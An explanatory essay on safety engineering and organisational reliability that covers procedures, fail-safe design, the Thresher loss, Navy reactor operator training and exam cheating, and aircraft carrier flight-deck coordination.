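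A good interface therefore has to show the machine's true state. When an operator presses a switch to close a valve, a light connected to the switch shows only that the operator pressed it, while a light connected to a sensor on the valve shows whether the valve has closed. This difference mattered at Three Mile Island. A warning light is also useless if its bulb has failed, so many cars briefly turn on all their warning lights at start-up. The sensors and checks cost money, and they can fail too.

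Designers can also build a machine so that faults leave it in a safe condition, which engineers call *fail-safe* design. In a typical lift, springs press the motor's brake shut and an electric current holds it open, so a power cut stops the car. In most civilian pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods up, and if the current fails, the rods drop into the core. These safeguards work without anyone first diagnosing the fault, but harmless faults also stop the machine, which can leave lift passengers stuck between floors.

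When a lift develops a fault, stopping is nearly always the right response. Shutting down a submarine's reactor is less clearly right, because the reactor still needs cooling and the crew may lose propulsion while submerged near an enemy. A naval designer therefore can't rely on automatic shutdown for every fault. Rickover put particular effort into preventing accidents, so that his crews would not depend too heavily on the equipment and procedures for coping with them.

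## Writing procedures for normal running and emergencies

Even a forgiving reactor needs sailors to start it, shut it down and deal with leaks, and those sailors did not design it. The Navy gives them *procedures*, written sequences of steps that engineers have approved in advance. A procedure lets an operator use the result of a designer's calculation without repeating it.

Suppose a designer has worked out that a pump will overheat if it runs for more than a minute with its outlet valve shut. The instructions for starting the pump can include this in several forms:

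- *Steps* put the actions in a safe order. The operator opens the inlet valve, starts the pump and then opens the outlet valve.
- *Limits* are figures that the operator must stay within, such as 60 seconds with the outlet valve shut.
- *Cautions* describe a danger, here an overheated pump. Writers put them before the step they apply to, because people often act on a line as soon as they have read it.
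- *Hold points* are places where the operator must stop until someone else has checked the work. A second sailor might confirm that the inlet valve is open and sign the page.

In Rickover's programme, technical staff who knew the plant's design prepared and approved the operating manuals. They revised the manuals constantly and applied what they learned from one plant to all the others. With 153 reactors, a fault that occurs in each one once in 150 years will appear about once a year, so sharing these lessons lets a crew prepare for failures it will probably never see. This works only if the engineers ashore hear about each failure, so Rickover set up a formal system for reporting problems, including faulty procedures. He also made the captain of every nuclear ship write to him periodically about the propulsion plant.

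A procedure can also become wrong when somebody changes the machine. Derek Meier, who trained as a Navy reactor operator, gives an example in Power Magazine's *Principles-Based Operations*. Engineers add a bearing to a conveyor belt but don't add it to the maintenance list. A worker who follows the list doesn't grease the new bearing, and it fails. Firing the worker won't fix the problem, because the next one will follow the same list.

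### Strict compliance

Rickover demanded "strict compliance" with the detailed procedures for normal operation and for *casualties*, the Navy's word for equipment failures and emergencies. Operators had to follow them even though the programme also taught them reactor theory. People who understood Kieras and Bovair's phaser panel could safely skip its useless steps. But on a reactor, a step that looks useless may protect against a fault the operator has never met, and the operator can't test this by skipping the step.

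Operators must follow procedures strictly, but if they find that a procedure is wrong or doesn't fit the state of the plant, they must stop, leave the equipment in a safe condition and report the problem. Meier's instructors taught "procedural compliance" and a "questioning attitude" among seven principles for standing watch. Another was "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. Meier, who now works for a consultancy, believes these principles explain the Navy's safety record, but this is an insider's opinion.

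The stop-and-report rule also helps other crews. If an operator notices a misprinted valve number and opens the right valve without reporting the misprint, the error stays in every other ship's copy, where a newer or more tired reader may miss it. Stopping to report causes delay, which a crew can usually accept during a routine start-up but perhaps not when water is coming in.

### Diagnosing the accident or protecting the core

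Most emergency procedures used to be *event-based*, with one set of steps for a steam leak, another for flooding and so on. The crew identifies the event and follows the matching steps, which works well when the event is obvious. In November 1960 the diesel-electric submarine USS *Barbel* was almost at her maximum operating depth when someone phoned to report flooding in the engine room. According to an official history published by the U.S. Department of Energy, the captain ordered the bow planes to full rise and the engines to full speed, isolated the compartment and blew the water out of the ballast tanks. Three minutes after the alarm, *Barbel* reached the surface with about 18 tons of water aboard.

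A reactor accident may be much harder to identify. Several leaks can produce the same falling pressure, and a crew that picks the wrong one will follow the wrong instructions. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which the operators misread the state of their plant, the American civilian industry rewrote its emergency procedures. The new ones were *symptom-based*, so operators could respond to instrument readings before they knew the cause. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the owners of boiling-water reactors, in which water boils inside the reactor itself, wrote procedures that go beyond the accidents analysts had postulated and cover sequences of failures that analysts consider very improbable. EDF Energy describes a similar "State Oriented Approach" for its plant.

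For pressurised-water reactors built by Westinghouse, the owners use a ranked list of six *critical safety functions*. Suppose that the pressure in the primary loop starts to fall, the reactor shuts itself down and emergency pumps begin injecting water. The cause might be a cracked pipe, a relief valve stuck open or a burst tube in a steam generator. The crew doesn't know which, and goes through the list:

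1. **Stopping the chain reaction.** The neutron instruments show less than 5 percent power, and it is falling. If it were not, the crew would drive in the control rods and inject boron.
2. **Cooling the core.** Sensors above the core show that the water is only a few degrees below its boiling point at the present pressure. That margin is too small, so the crew leaves the emergency pumps running. A reading above 1,200°F (about 650°C) would mean that the core was badly overheating.
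3. **Removing the heat.** At least one steam generator has enough water to carry heat away from the primary loop. If none did, the crew would try to restore the supply of feedwater.
4. **Protecting the reactor vessel.** Cold water from the emergency pumps could crack the thick steel if it chilled it quickly under high pressure. The temperature is falling slowly enough.
5. **Protecting the containment building.** The pressure inside the building has risen a little, but not enough to need the water sprays.
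6. **Keeping the right amount of water in the loop.** The level in the pressuriser is low, and the emergency pumps are already raising it.

The crew then starts again at the top. Each check also produces a colour, and operators deal with a red condition anywhere on the list before an orange one. If two conditions have the same colour, they deal with the one higher on the list first. The water level can come last even when the plant has a leak, because a loss of water that threatens the core will show up at the second check. The sixth check is mainly for smaller departures from the normal level.

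By this point the crew has protected the core without knowing where the water is going, but it still needs to find out. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a review of the new guidelines, concluded that they could work well in theory, but raised the concern that different accidents can share the same symptoms. A burst steam generator tube, for example, lets radioactive water into the secondary loop, and from there it can escape outside the containment building. The more water the crew injects, the more leaks out. The crew therefore has to find the damaged steam generator, isolate it and lower the pressure in the primary loop.

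Westinghouse plants therefore use both kinds of procedure. The crew tries to diagnose the accident and follows the steps for it, but keeps checking the safety functions in case the diagnosis is wrong. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, the regulator inspected the new procedures at 28 plants and published what it learned.

### Evidence from operating theatres

It is hard to measure how much safety a reactor's procedures add, because accidents are rare and no fleet runs without them for comparison. Data on surgery are better because complications are common enough to count. An important difference between surgical checklists and reactor procedures is that the surgeon already knows how to operate. The checklist reminds the team of steps they know but sometimes forget, such as confirming the patient's identity or giving antibiotics on time.

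*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Teams went through it before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent among 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8 percent among 3,955 patients afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent. The study had no control group, and people may take more care when they know researchers are watching.

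Ontario then asked all its hospitals to use surgical checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared three-month periods before and after the change at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

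These results conflict less than they seem to. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so they rule out a halving but not a modest benefit. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of dying to begin with. In the earlier study, most of the fall in deaths came from the four poorer hospitals, and the fall at the four richer ones was not statistically significant. How hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had local teams who trained the staff, while many in Ontario were complying with an order. The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick the boxes even if nobody stops to listen.

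Later research suggests that surgical checklists help, but how much is uncertain. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, while the fall in deaths, from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, was not statistically significant. Abbott and colleagues (2018), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, pooled 11 studies and found 25 percent lower odds of death with a checklist. They cautioned that hospitals that use checklists routinely may give better care anyway. A checklist seems to help when a team uses it properly, but ordering people to fill one in may achieve little.

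### USS Thresher

A procedure can also endanger a crew that follows it properly. USS *Thresher*, then the U.S. Navy's most advanced nuclear submarine, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-dive test off Cape Cod, after nine months in a shipyard. All 129 people aboard died, including 112 crew members and 17 shipyard staff (U.S. Navy, *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher*, 2020). According to published naval histories, *Thresher*'s maximum operating depth was 1,300 feet, nearly twice that of earlier submarines.

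Navy listening equipment indicated that *Thresher*'s main coolant pumps, which move water through the reactor, stopped or slowed at about 9:11 a.m. Two minutes later the crew sent an escort ship this message, reproduced in the U.S. Naval Institute's *57-years later* (2020): "Experiencing minor difficulties. Have positive up angle. Am attempting to blow." At 9:18 the escort's navigator heard what sounded like a ship breaking up.

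The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) gives the court's opinion that water probably entered the engine room through a hole two to five inches across, and that an electrical fault then shut down the reactor. The court also faulted the weak system for blowing the ballast tanks and the "inadequate operating procedures" for responding to flooding and loss of reactor power.

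One of these procedures required the crew to shut off steam to the engine room after a scram, so that the turbines would not cool the reactor too fast. This also stopped the main engines and the generators that produced most of the ship's electricity, leaving only a small electric motor for propulsion, which took time to start. Rickover testified that a reactor still held enough heat after a scram to make the steam needed to reach the surface, according to a volunteer research team's article for the U.S. Naval Institute. His staff had already written a procedure for using that heat for a few minutes, but he did not approve it for general use until after *Thresher* sank.

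Captain James Collins, who served in USS *George Washington*, told the same team that his captain's standing orders already required the crew to keep the steam flowing in certain conditions, such as when the submarine was deep. Rickover allowed this exception.

Running *Thresher*'s coolant pumps at fast speed made a reactor shutdown more likely. The crew had apparently chosen that setting so that the submarine could reach full speed at once in an emergency. But at fast speed the pumps needed the steam-driven generators, so if the generators stopped, the pumps stopped and the reactor scrammed. The pumps could have kept running on battery power at slow speed. The court found that submariners did not generally recognize this advantage. Engineers could have worked it out from the plant's design, but nobody had put it into the deep-dive procedure.

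The crew's other way to surface was to blow the ballast tanks with compressed air, but submariners almost never did this at full pressure in deep water. When investigators tried a long blow on *Thresher*'s sister ship, USS *Tinosa*, ice formed on small strainers in the air valves and blocked the flow. The shipyard engineers who planned the test hadn't known the strainers were there.

After the loss, the Navy approved the use of leftover steam. It also introduced a "fast recovery startup", which let crews restart a reactor faster after a scram.

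### The dispute over the cause

The court warned that conjecture might "become accepted as fact", and people still disagree about what happened. USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* gives a rival account, based on the underwater recordings. In this account, the frequency of the ship's electrical supply wavered for two minutes, then a main electrical circuit failed. The pumps stopped, the reactor shut down, and the submarine did not flood until its hull collapsed.

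Bruce Rule, the analyst who gave the acoustic evidence to the court, maintains that the pumps were running fast and then stopped. According to the research team's earlier article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2020), Rickover's staff considered this evidence "very unsubstantial", and experts who had supported Rule signed statements changing their testimony. Rule says Rickover's office pressured them. The team suspects that small leaks or poor ballasting made the submarine too heavy, and doubts there was major flooding. The Navy stands by the court's findings.

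The two accounts differ mainly on why the reactor shut down. In both, *Thresher* was deep, sinking and without its main engines, so the rule about shutting off the steam matters either way. But if the court was right about the flooding, a few minutes of steam might not have saved the submarine.

### SUBSAFE

The court also found people ignoring written instructions. In August 1962 the Navy's Bureau of Ships had ordered the shipyard to test *Thresher*'s older silver-brazed pipe joints with ultrasound. The yard tested 145 of more than 3,000, and 13.8 percent were below standard. It then stopped testing to avoid delaying the ship, and did not tell the bureau about the results or the decision. At the same rate, roughly 400 of the untested joints would also have been below standard. Several senior officers had argued that any joint that survived more than 40 dives to maximum depth must be sound.

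The Navy responded in 1963 with the Submarine Safety Program, or *SUBSAFE*. It sets standards for materials, workmanship and procedures in every system exposed to sea pressure or needed to recover from flooding. Before the Navy certifies a submarine, the shipyard must produce records, such as test results and signed inspections, that prove the work meets the standards. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine at sea since then. USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not fully certified.

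### When to depart from a procedure

Rickover said that a crew could override reactor procedures to save the ship, although the Naval Institute article reports that others dispute that this was allowed. Even with permission, *Thresher*'s officers would have needed to know how much heat remained in the core, how long it would last and how much cooling the reactor could stand before they could keep the steam flowing with any confidence. They also had only about seven minutes between the change in the pumps and the collapse of the hull. The captain of *George Washington* was in a much better position, because he had settled the question with Rickover's agreement before the submarine went to sea.

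No one can arrange every exception in advance. US regulations therefore allow civilian reactor operators to depart from their licence conditions in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no permitted action that would protect them as well. A licensed senior operator must first approve the departure. The shipyard's decision to stop testing joints would not meet this standard, because nobody was in immediate danger and the managers had months to ask the bureau.

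An operator should depart from a procedure only when following it would clearly do more harm and there is no time to ask. The operator must also know why the step is there and what is likely to happen without it. Someone who knows only that a valve should be shut after a scram can't judge the risk of leaving it open, and will usually do better to follow the text. An operator who does leave it open should tell the rest of the crew, so that nobody acts as if it were shut. Reporting the departure afterwards lets the engineers ashore decide whether to change the procedure for every ship.

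## Training and qualifying a submarine's reactor operators

The Navy expects its operators to follow procedures closely, notice when a procedure doesn't fit the plant, and know the reason for a step before they leave it out. An eighteen-year-old recruit who can't do any of this may be controlling a submarine's reactor without an instructor about two years later.

The two fullest accounts of the training date from 1979. Rickover gave Congress the first, a long description, along with his testimony. The second, *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs* (Denton, 1979), compares the Navy's training with that of civilian operators. Harold Denton directed reactor regulation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its commissioners had asked for the comparison a month after the Three Mile Island accident. He took his description of the Navy from Rickover's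 statement, so the two accounts are not independent. Both describe the programme's rules but don't measure how well people followed them.

### Selection

In 1979 an enlisted applicant needed a high-school diploma, at least a C in a year of algebra, and high scores in mathematics and science on both the armed forces' general aptitude test and a special test for the nuclear field. The Navy also looked at character. A serious offence ruled an applicant out, and frequent traffic violations could too if they suggested recklessness or a disregard for authority.

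Officers needed a college degree with courses in mathematics and science. Several senior members of Rickover's staff interviewed them in Washington, and then Rickover interviewed them himself. Other senior naval officers kept urging him to drop the interviews, set an academic standard and let the training eliminate unsuitable candidates. Rickover answered that he used the interviews to identify some candidates who had good grades but would fail the course, and others who would pass it but whom he would not trust with a reactor at sea. He gave no figures for either group. The second claim is also hard to check, because the people he rejected never ran one of his reactors.

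About 12 percent of the officers and 20 percent of the enlisted students he accepted still failed academically during the year of nuclear training. An enlisted student who failed could work in the same trade on a conventionally powered ship, so the Navy still got some use from the earlier training.

### From trade school to a working reactor

An enlisted recruit first learns a trade, such as machinist's mate, electrician's mate or electronics technician. Nuclear power school follows, then several months on a working reactor. The 2025 report of the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes much the same sequence as the 1979 accounts:

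| | 1979 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade school | Two to five months, alongside sailors bound for conventional ships | A separate school for nuclear recruits |
| Nuclear power school | Six months, about 700 classroom hours | 24 weeks |
| Level of teaching, enlisted | Undergraduate | First-year college |
| Level of teaching, officers | Up to graduate | Graduate |
| Working reactor | About six months, at one of eight land-based plants | 24 weeks, on a moored training ship or at a land-based plant |
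| Simulators | None | A supplement to the reactor |
| On joining a ship | Qualify again | Qualify again |

Seven hundred hours of class in six months is about 27 hours a week, before homework. Enlisted students took mathematics, physics, heat transfer and fluid flow, reactor principles, chemistry, materials, radiation and plant systems. Officers also studied electrical engineering and reactor dynamics, or how a reactor's power changes over time. Mathematics instructors avoided abstract equations and used formulas that students would need in their other courses. One of the Navy's reactor laboratories reviewed the list of topics for every subject, so the people who designed the plant had a say in what its operators learned. Headquarters approved the list.

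Students had a quiz every week, a two-hour exam about every ten days and a four-hour exam at the end. The school banned multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. An essay question might ask why a reactor's power rises when the turbines take more steam. A student could pick "the coolant gets cooler" from a list without knowing why it matters. Writing an essay requires the student to connect the steam, the water's temperature, its density and the neutrons in the right order, so the instructor can see which link is missing. However, a student with a good memory can still learn the whole explanation by heart.

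Training on a working reactor began with five weeks of lectures and study, 12 hours a day. Students then joined crews that ran the plant around the clock. They spent about four hours on each of some 60 systems, including an instructor's questioning. They followed the pipes through the hull by hand, then drew the system from memory. When an instructor was satisfied, he signed the student's record. Each student needed about 1,000 signatures in six months, or nearly 40 a week, and instructors embossed some of them to prevent forgery.

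Students also stood *watches*, or periods of duty at one station. The student did the work while a qualified instructor remained responsible for the station. Before a student started a pump, for example, the instructor would ask the purpose of each step and then, "What would happen if you did not do that step?" The plant ran at constant power during the first watches, and later watches included start-ups, shutdowns and casualty drills. At one site, an officer had to stand at least 180 hours of training watches, 70 percent of them at the stations of people he would later supervise.

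*Qualification* is formal certification that a person may run a station alone. To qualify, a student needed a satisfactory average grade for the watches and had to pass a final written examination, which lasted four hours for enlisted students and eight for officers. Officers also stood a final watch before a board of three: a representative of Rickover's office, a senior manager of the plant and the engineering officer instructing on that watch. Each member graded the watch separately, and the student had to pass with all three.

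The last step in qualifying was an oral examination, which usually took two to three hours for an officer. Students failed if any examiner gave them a failing grade in any subject. They then received extra training and a second attempt, usually before more senior examiners. A student who failed twice normally left the programme. Students who passed stood watches without an instructor beside them for the rest of the course.

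Rickover would not let simulators replace any of this. He argued that when a student makes a mistake on a simulator, the instructor moves a switch back and carries on, so students come to expect no consequences. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because his own instructors stopped students who were about to make a mistake on the real reactor. Still, students on a running plant have to deal with whatever it does, including things a simulator's programmers may have left out. Simulators, however, can reproduce accidents that nobody would stage on a running plant. The Navy now uses both. Its simulators include copies of entire submarine engine rooms, but every student must still qualify on an operating reactor before going to sea.

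### Qualifying again at sea

A newly qualified sailor who joins a submarine can't stand watch there yet. The plant may differ from the one at the training site, and the sailor has to study its systems, trace its pipes, collect a new set of signatures, and pass written and oral examinations again. In 1979, a technician who tested water chemistry could requalify for that job in a few days, because the equipment was very similar everywhere, but usually needed weeks or months to qualify at other stations.

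Everyone in the engineering crew also worked through a common course on reactor theory, system design, chemistry and the principles behind the procedures. A sailor could qualify at some simpler stations after completing part of the course, but a reactor operator had to complete it all. The captain then had to personally certify each reactor operator. New officers usually needed three to six months to qualify as *engineering officer of the watch*, the person who directs the propulsion plant during a watch.

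### Where each person's knowledge stops

The engineering officer of the watch must know the whole plant and show during training that he or she can work at every station. Enlisted operators know their own station in detail and the other systems in outline. A reactor operator, for example, needs to know how a failed feedwater pump will affect the reactor, but not how to take the pump apart.

The U.S. Navy's *Electronics Technician, Nuclear Power (ETN)* (2026) lists, by pay grade, the tasks of the sailors who control the reactor. On submarines, the most junior operators must know the theory behind the reactor and the steam plant. They start the reactor up, run it, shut it down and respond to emergencies. They also do routine maintenance on the systems that move the control rods and protect the reactor, but diagnosing and repairing faults in those systems appear only at the next grade up, among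 a supervisor's duties. Neither job includes designing the core or calculating the plant's limits.

How much operators must know about a subject can change. In 1979 Rickover said that most enlisted operators learned only as much chemistry and radiation control as they needed for their jobs and their own safety. Specialists took another three months of training in those subjects. The 2026 standard requires "detailed knowledge" of both from everyone who operates the reactor controls, although it doesn't define how much detail is enough.

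The officers above the supervisors have further training. In 1979, an officer who wanted to become a ship's chief engineer needed two years aboard a nuclear ship. He then went to headquarters for a seven-and-a-half-hour written examination and, the next day, three oral examinations. Future captains of nuclear submarines took a 13-week course there on the plant of the ship they would command. The Navy still requires all its nuclear-trained officers to take an engineering examination and captains to take a course at headquarters.

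Even captains rely on the laboratories and headquarters to design the core and set the plant's limits. Private companies make the major components, and the heaviest take four to eight years to machine, weld and test.

A junior operator can usually get help from someone who knows more. Suppose two instruments show different readings for coolant temperature when they should show the same one. The operator follows the procedure and tells the engineering officer of the watch. A supervisor tests the circuits and replaces a faulty card. If the new card fails too, the ship's engineer looks for a common cause in the technical manuals. The captain reports the fault to headquarters, where engineers can compare it with reports from other ships and consult the laboratories.

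This works only if the junior operator knows enough to see that the readings should agree. It also takes time, and a submarine crew hiding from an enemy may not want to transmit a question.

### Drills and loss of qualification

Rickover assumed that operators forget what they have learned, even if they stand watch regularly, so he required everyone to requalify completely every two years. An engineering officer of the watch had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month. An officer who stood fewer came off the list of qualified people until he completed extra training. Anyone who was away from a station for more than six months had to requalify there from the beginning.

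Eight hours a month is a low minimum, and quiet watches give little practice in emergencies, so crews held casualty drills. The ship's engineer wrote a guide for each drill, and the captain approved the guide and each use of it. Some drills came as a surprise, while others followed a lesson on the procedure, especially if the drill was difficult or the plant had been shut down for a long time.

The crew couldn't cause every casualty for real, so monitors had to imitate the signs of some of them. A monitor might hold a card over a pressure gauge and keep changing the reading on the card. A safety observer stepped in if someone made a mistake that could endanger the reactor. The monitors also corrected other mistakes on the spot if letting them pass would teach bad habits. Afterwards, the monitors compared what the crew had done with the manuals, and the engineer went over the mistakes with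 the crew.

A ship's officers may not notice a weakness they share with their crew, so an outside board spent two to five days aboard each ship every year. The board, led by a senior captain who had commanded a nuclear ship, questioned operators, inspected the plant and watched drills. Before a ship first started up a new reactor core, Rickover's staff examined the crew, and he personally approved the result.

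Captains also wrote to him directly, and their letters included a summary of the training they had carried out. At the training reactors, several people wrote to him every week, including his local representatives, the contractor's managers and the senior naval officer. These separate letters made it harder for one manager to hide a problem, but the writers could report only what they had noticed.

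### Civilian operators in 1979

Denton judged civilian industry training for the first operators of a new plant to be similar to the Navy's. The civilian training began about two years before the reactor received its fuel. People without nuclear experience took 12 weeks of basic courses and six weeks of lectures on the plant's design. They spent four months observing a working plant and using a simulator, and about a year at their own site. Operators who joined after startup trained at the plant, with at least 500 hours of lectures and three months of observation and practice at the controls.

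The civilian operators needed broader knowledge of their plant than enlisted Navy operators did. An NRC licence covered all the plant's systems, while an enlisted Navy operator needed detailed knowledge only of his own part. But the NRC licensed only the control-room operators and their supervisors. The rest of the staff completed a training programme but needed no licence, whereas everyone who ran propulsion equipment on a nuclear ship had to qualify.

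The two systems also differed in how they tested people's readiness for emergencies. An NRC examiner described the symptoms of an accident to an applicant, who pointed to the controls he would use and explained what he would do. Many utilities also used simulators to train operators for accidents. The Navy held drills aboard ship, and its annual board watched them, while the NRC's inspections did not include drills. The Navy's methods do not guarantee against error, since former Navy operators were on duty at Three Mile Island.

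### What culture adds

Besides examinations and watch lists, a strong shared culture helps shape how a submarine's crew behaves, according to Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender's study of the US nuclear submarine, *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995). They started from a problem the sociologist Charles Perrow had raised. A dangerous and complicated plant seems to need strict central control, because a mistake in one part spreads quickly to others. It also seems to need people on the spot who can act on their own judgement, because nobody at the centre can foresee every fault. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both.

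Bierly and Spender argue that culture can support the formal chain of command. If everyone has learned the same principles and standards, a captain can rely on a junior sailor to act sensibly before an order arrives. The Navy's training could help produce such a culture, because its operators attend the same schools, answer the same kinds of questions and spend months under instructors who have been to sea. An officer who has stood watch at a sailor's station has a better idea of what that sailor can see, and may be more willing to believe an unwelcome report.

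The argument is plausible, but a study of one organisation can't establish how much difference culture makes. Submarine crews are also carefully selected, trained for a long time and inspected often, and their reactors tolerate mistakes. To separate the effect of culture, researchers would need to compare crews with the same training and equipment but different attitudes, and they don't have such crews. Members of a close crew can also hide things from inspectors out of loyalty to each other.

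### Cheating on USS Memphis and at Charleston

In 2010 the Navy discovered that sailors on the attack submarine USS *Memphis* had shared answers to a nuclear training examination. It dismissed the captain and disciplined about a tenth of the crew. According to the investigators' report, which the Associated Press obtained, sailors had received answers by email before qualification examinations, taken tests without supervision, and openly asked officers for the answer key. Some of the people responsible for upholding the standard were therefore helping others to evade it.

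A larger case followed at the training reactors in Charleston, South Carolina. In February 2014 the Navy announced that 20 to 30 sailors there might have cheated. By August investigators had implicated 78 and traced the cheating back to at least 2007, and the Navy was expelling at least 34 of them. The suspects were experienced sailors who had shared answers to the exams they needed to qualify as instructors.

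This affected more than their own records, because a student's 1,000 signatures are good evidence of knowledge only if the instructors who give them understand the plant and are willing to withhold a signature. Embossing can show that a signature is genuine, but not that the signer knew the subject.

The inspections and reports to headquarters did not expose the cheating for at least seven years. It came to light when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. This is some evidence for Bierly and Spender's view, since the sailor's honesty exposed what the formal checks had missed. But people in the same workplace had kept the secret for years, so its culture had also protected the cheating.

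The admiral in charge of the programme said that the Charleston reactors had run safely throughout. Safe operation doesn't show whether the watches, drills and oral examinations gave the staff enough knowledge even without an honest written test, or whether nothing happened in those years that required the knowledge they lacked.

The pressure to cheat may come partly from the tests. Rickover wanted the examinations aboard ship to challenge even the most knowledgeable crew members. A test that hard can reveal what the best operators don't know, but an average operator may see it as an obstacle with little connection to the job. Cheating becomes more tempting if failing also means extra study on top of a full watch schedule.

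People can memorise answers to leaked essay questions too, so banning multiple-choice questions doesn't solve this problem. In 1979 examiners at the training reactors drew written examinations from a bank of questions that several people had checked. This made the tests more accurate and consistent, but anyone who copied the bank could prepare for most of the questions they might face. The Navy limited how often examiners could reuse a question, which helps only if they keep writing new ones.

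A written exam score is therefore good evidence of understanding only when the questions are new to the student and the exam is supervised. Oral examinations and drills are harder to pass without understanding, because the examiner can change the problem. For example, a student may have memorised an explanation of why a pump's inlet valve must be open before the pump starts, but the examiner can then ask what the gauges would show if the valve were only half open.

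## Organising an aircraft carrier's crew when no one knows the whole job

Nobody aboard an aircraft carrier, including the captain, knows everything involved in flying jets from its deck, whereas a submarine's engineering officer of the watch has to know the whole propulsion plant. In the 1980s researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, went to sea to find out how carrier crews manage without anyone who knows the whole job. Their findings started a long debate about whether good organisation can prevent accidents in dangerous technology.

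### A launch and a landing

Before a launch, the aircraft handling officer decides where each jet parks and in what order they move. He uses a model of the deck to see which jets can get out past the others, but he relies on the squadrons' mechanics to tell him which are fit to fly. A *plane captain*, often a sailor of about twenty, looks after one jet and knows its recent faults. Fuel crews know how much fuel it has taken on, and ordnance crews know how to load and arm its weapons.

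The pilot can't see the jet's wheels, so a director on the deck guides the pilot onto the catapult with hand signals. A sailor holds up a board showing the jet's weight, and the pilot signals that the figure is right. The catapult crew trusts that confirmation and uses the weight and the wind speed to set the catapult's force. The pilot has to trust their setting, because too little force would drop the jet into the sea and too much could damage it. Inspectors look for leaks and loose panels while the pilot tests the engines and controls. When everyone has signalled that they are ready, the catapult officer launches the jet.

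A returning jet touches down at about 170 mph and catches a steel cable with a hook under its tail. The landing area is about 330 feet long, according to the U.S. Navy. To stop in that distance, the jet must decelerate at almost three times gravity, more than four times the rate implied by the Highway Code's figures for a car. Each cable runs to an *arresting-gear engine* below deck, which absorbs the jet's energy. Operators set the engine for the jet's weight. Too high a setting can pull the hook out, and too low a setting can let the jet roll off the end of the deck.

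The operators work in compartments where they can't see the jet, so somebody has to tell them what is coming. The *landing signal officer*, a pilot who stands beside the landing area, can see the approach and order the jet to go round again. The air boss, who runs flight operations from the tower, knows which aircraft are waiting to land and whether the deck is clear.

### The Berkeley study

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) is based on observations aboard two carriers, USS *Carl Vinson* and USS *Enterprise*. The researchers followed the ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a new carrier, USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. The project included air traffic control and a Californian electricity company because the team wanted to study organisations that seemed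 likely to fail but rarely did. The researchers mostly observed and talked to people. Roberts later explained in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires are of little use until researchers know enough about an organisation to ask sensible questions.

The team concluded that no one, on or off the ship, could know the content and order of every task. The Navy had run into this problem when it installed a computer system called ZOG on *Carl Vinson*. The system needed almost complete information about the ship's operations to work as intended, and nobody had it. One of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on the model of the deck and jammed them in so badly that a real crew would have had to push one over the side.

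Manuals described individual tasks in detail and warned against actions that had caused accidents, but they rarely explained how the tasks fitted together. Even ships of the same class differed, so crews had to work out much of this at sea. The knowledge was spread over many people, as it was among the telephone engineers who depended on George and his binders. On a carrier, though, the experts kept leaving, with almost the entire crew changing about every forty months and half the officers each year.

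The researchers credited three things with preserving what the crew knew. *Chief petty officers*, senior enlisted specialists, often spent many years in the same line of work and moved between similar ships. Many officers had served on other carriers. People arrived and left a few at a time, so someone aboard could always teach the newcomers, except after a major refit. Everyone but the most junior both taught and learned, and Rochlin and colleagues compared the ship to a huge school.

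This system needs time at sea. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish it during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. The researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and the crew were unhappy with their own performance.

Overlapping checks also helped to make up for inexperience. Separate teams set the four arresting-gear engines by hand, and others repeated the settings aloud in the tower and beside the landing area. As many as a dozen people might be listening, and experienced sailors reacted at once to anything that sounded wrong, even though they did not follow every word. By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on *Enterprise*, which took about a million engine settings, and there was no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. However, crews did not record errors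 they corrected in time, so the figures can't show how often the checks prevented an accident.

The Navy's ranks form a steep hierarchy, but the researchers found that flight operations often worked differently. Officers from different units planned the next day's flying largely by arguing until they agreed. On the flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to stop operations if they saw a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors often publicly praised sailors who made the right call, and nobody would punish a sailor for a mistaken one. This partly answers Perrow's doubt that an organisation could combine central control with local judgement. The crew followed standard procedures and a chain of command, but authority could pass briefly to whoever had seen a danger.

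### Attention and the five traits

In *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, and Karlene Roberts tried to explain how a crew can act intelligently when none of its members understands the whole operation. They described "heedful interrelating", in which each person does a job, keeps in mind how it fits with everyone else's, and adjusts it to suit the joint task. For example, a flight-deck director who parks a jet exactly where he was told has done his own job. He acts heedfully if he also notices that its exhaust will point at a crew loading bombs and turns the jet a little.

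Weick and Roberts expected accidents to become more likely as this attention declined, even if everyone still did their own tasks correctly. They also warned that a close, long-established group could become careless about how its work fitted together, while a new group could be attentive. The account suits a ship with such high turnover, but it is hard to test because anyone who already knows that a landing went wrong will easily find a moment when somebody wasn't paying attention.

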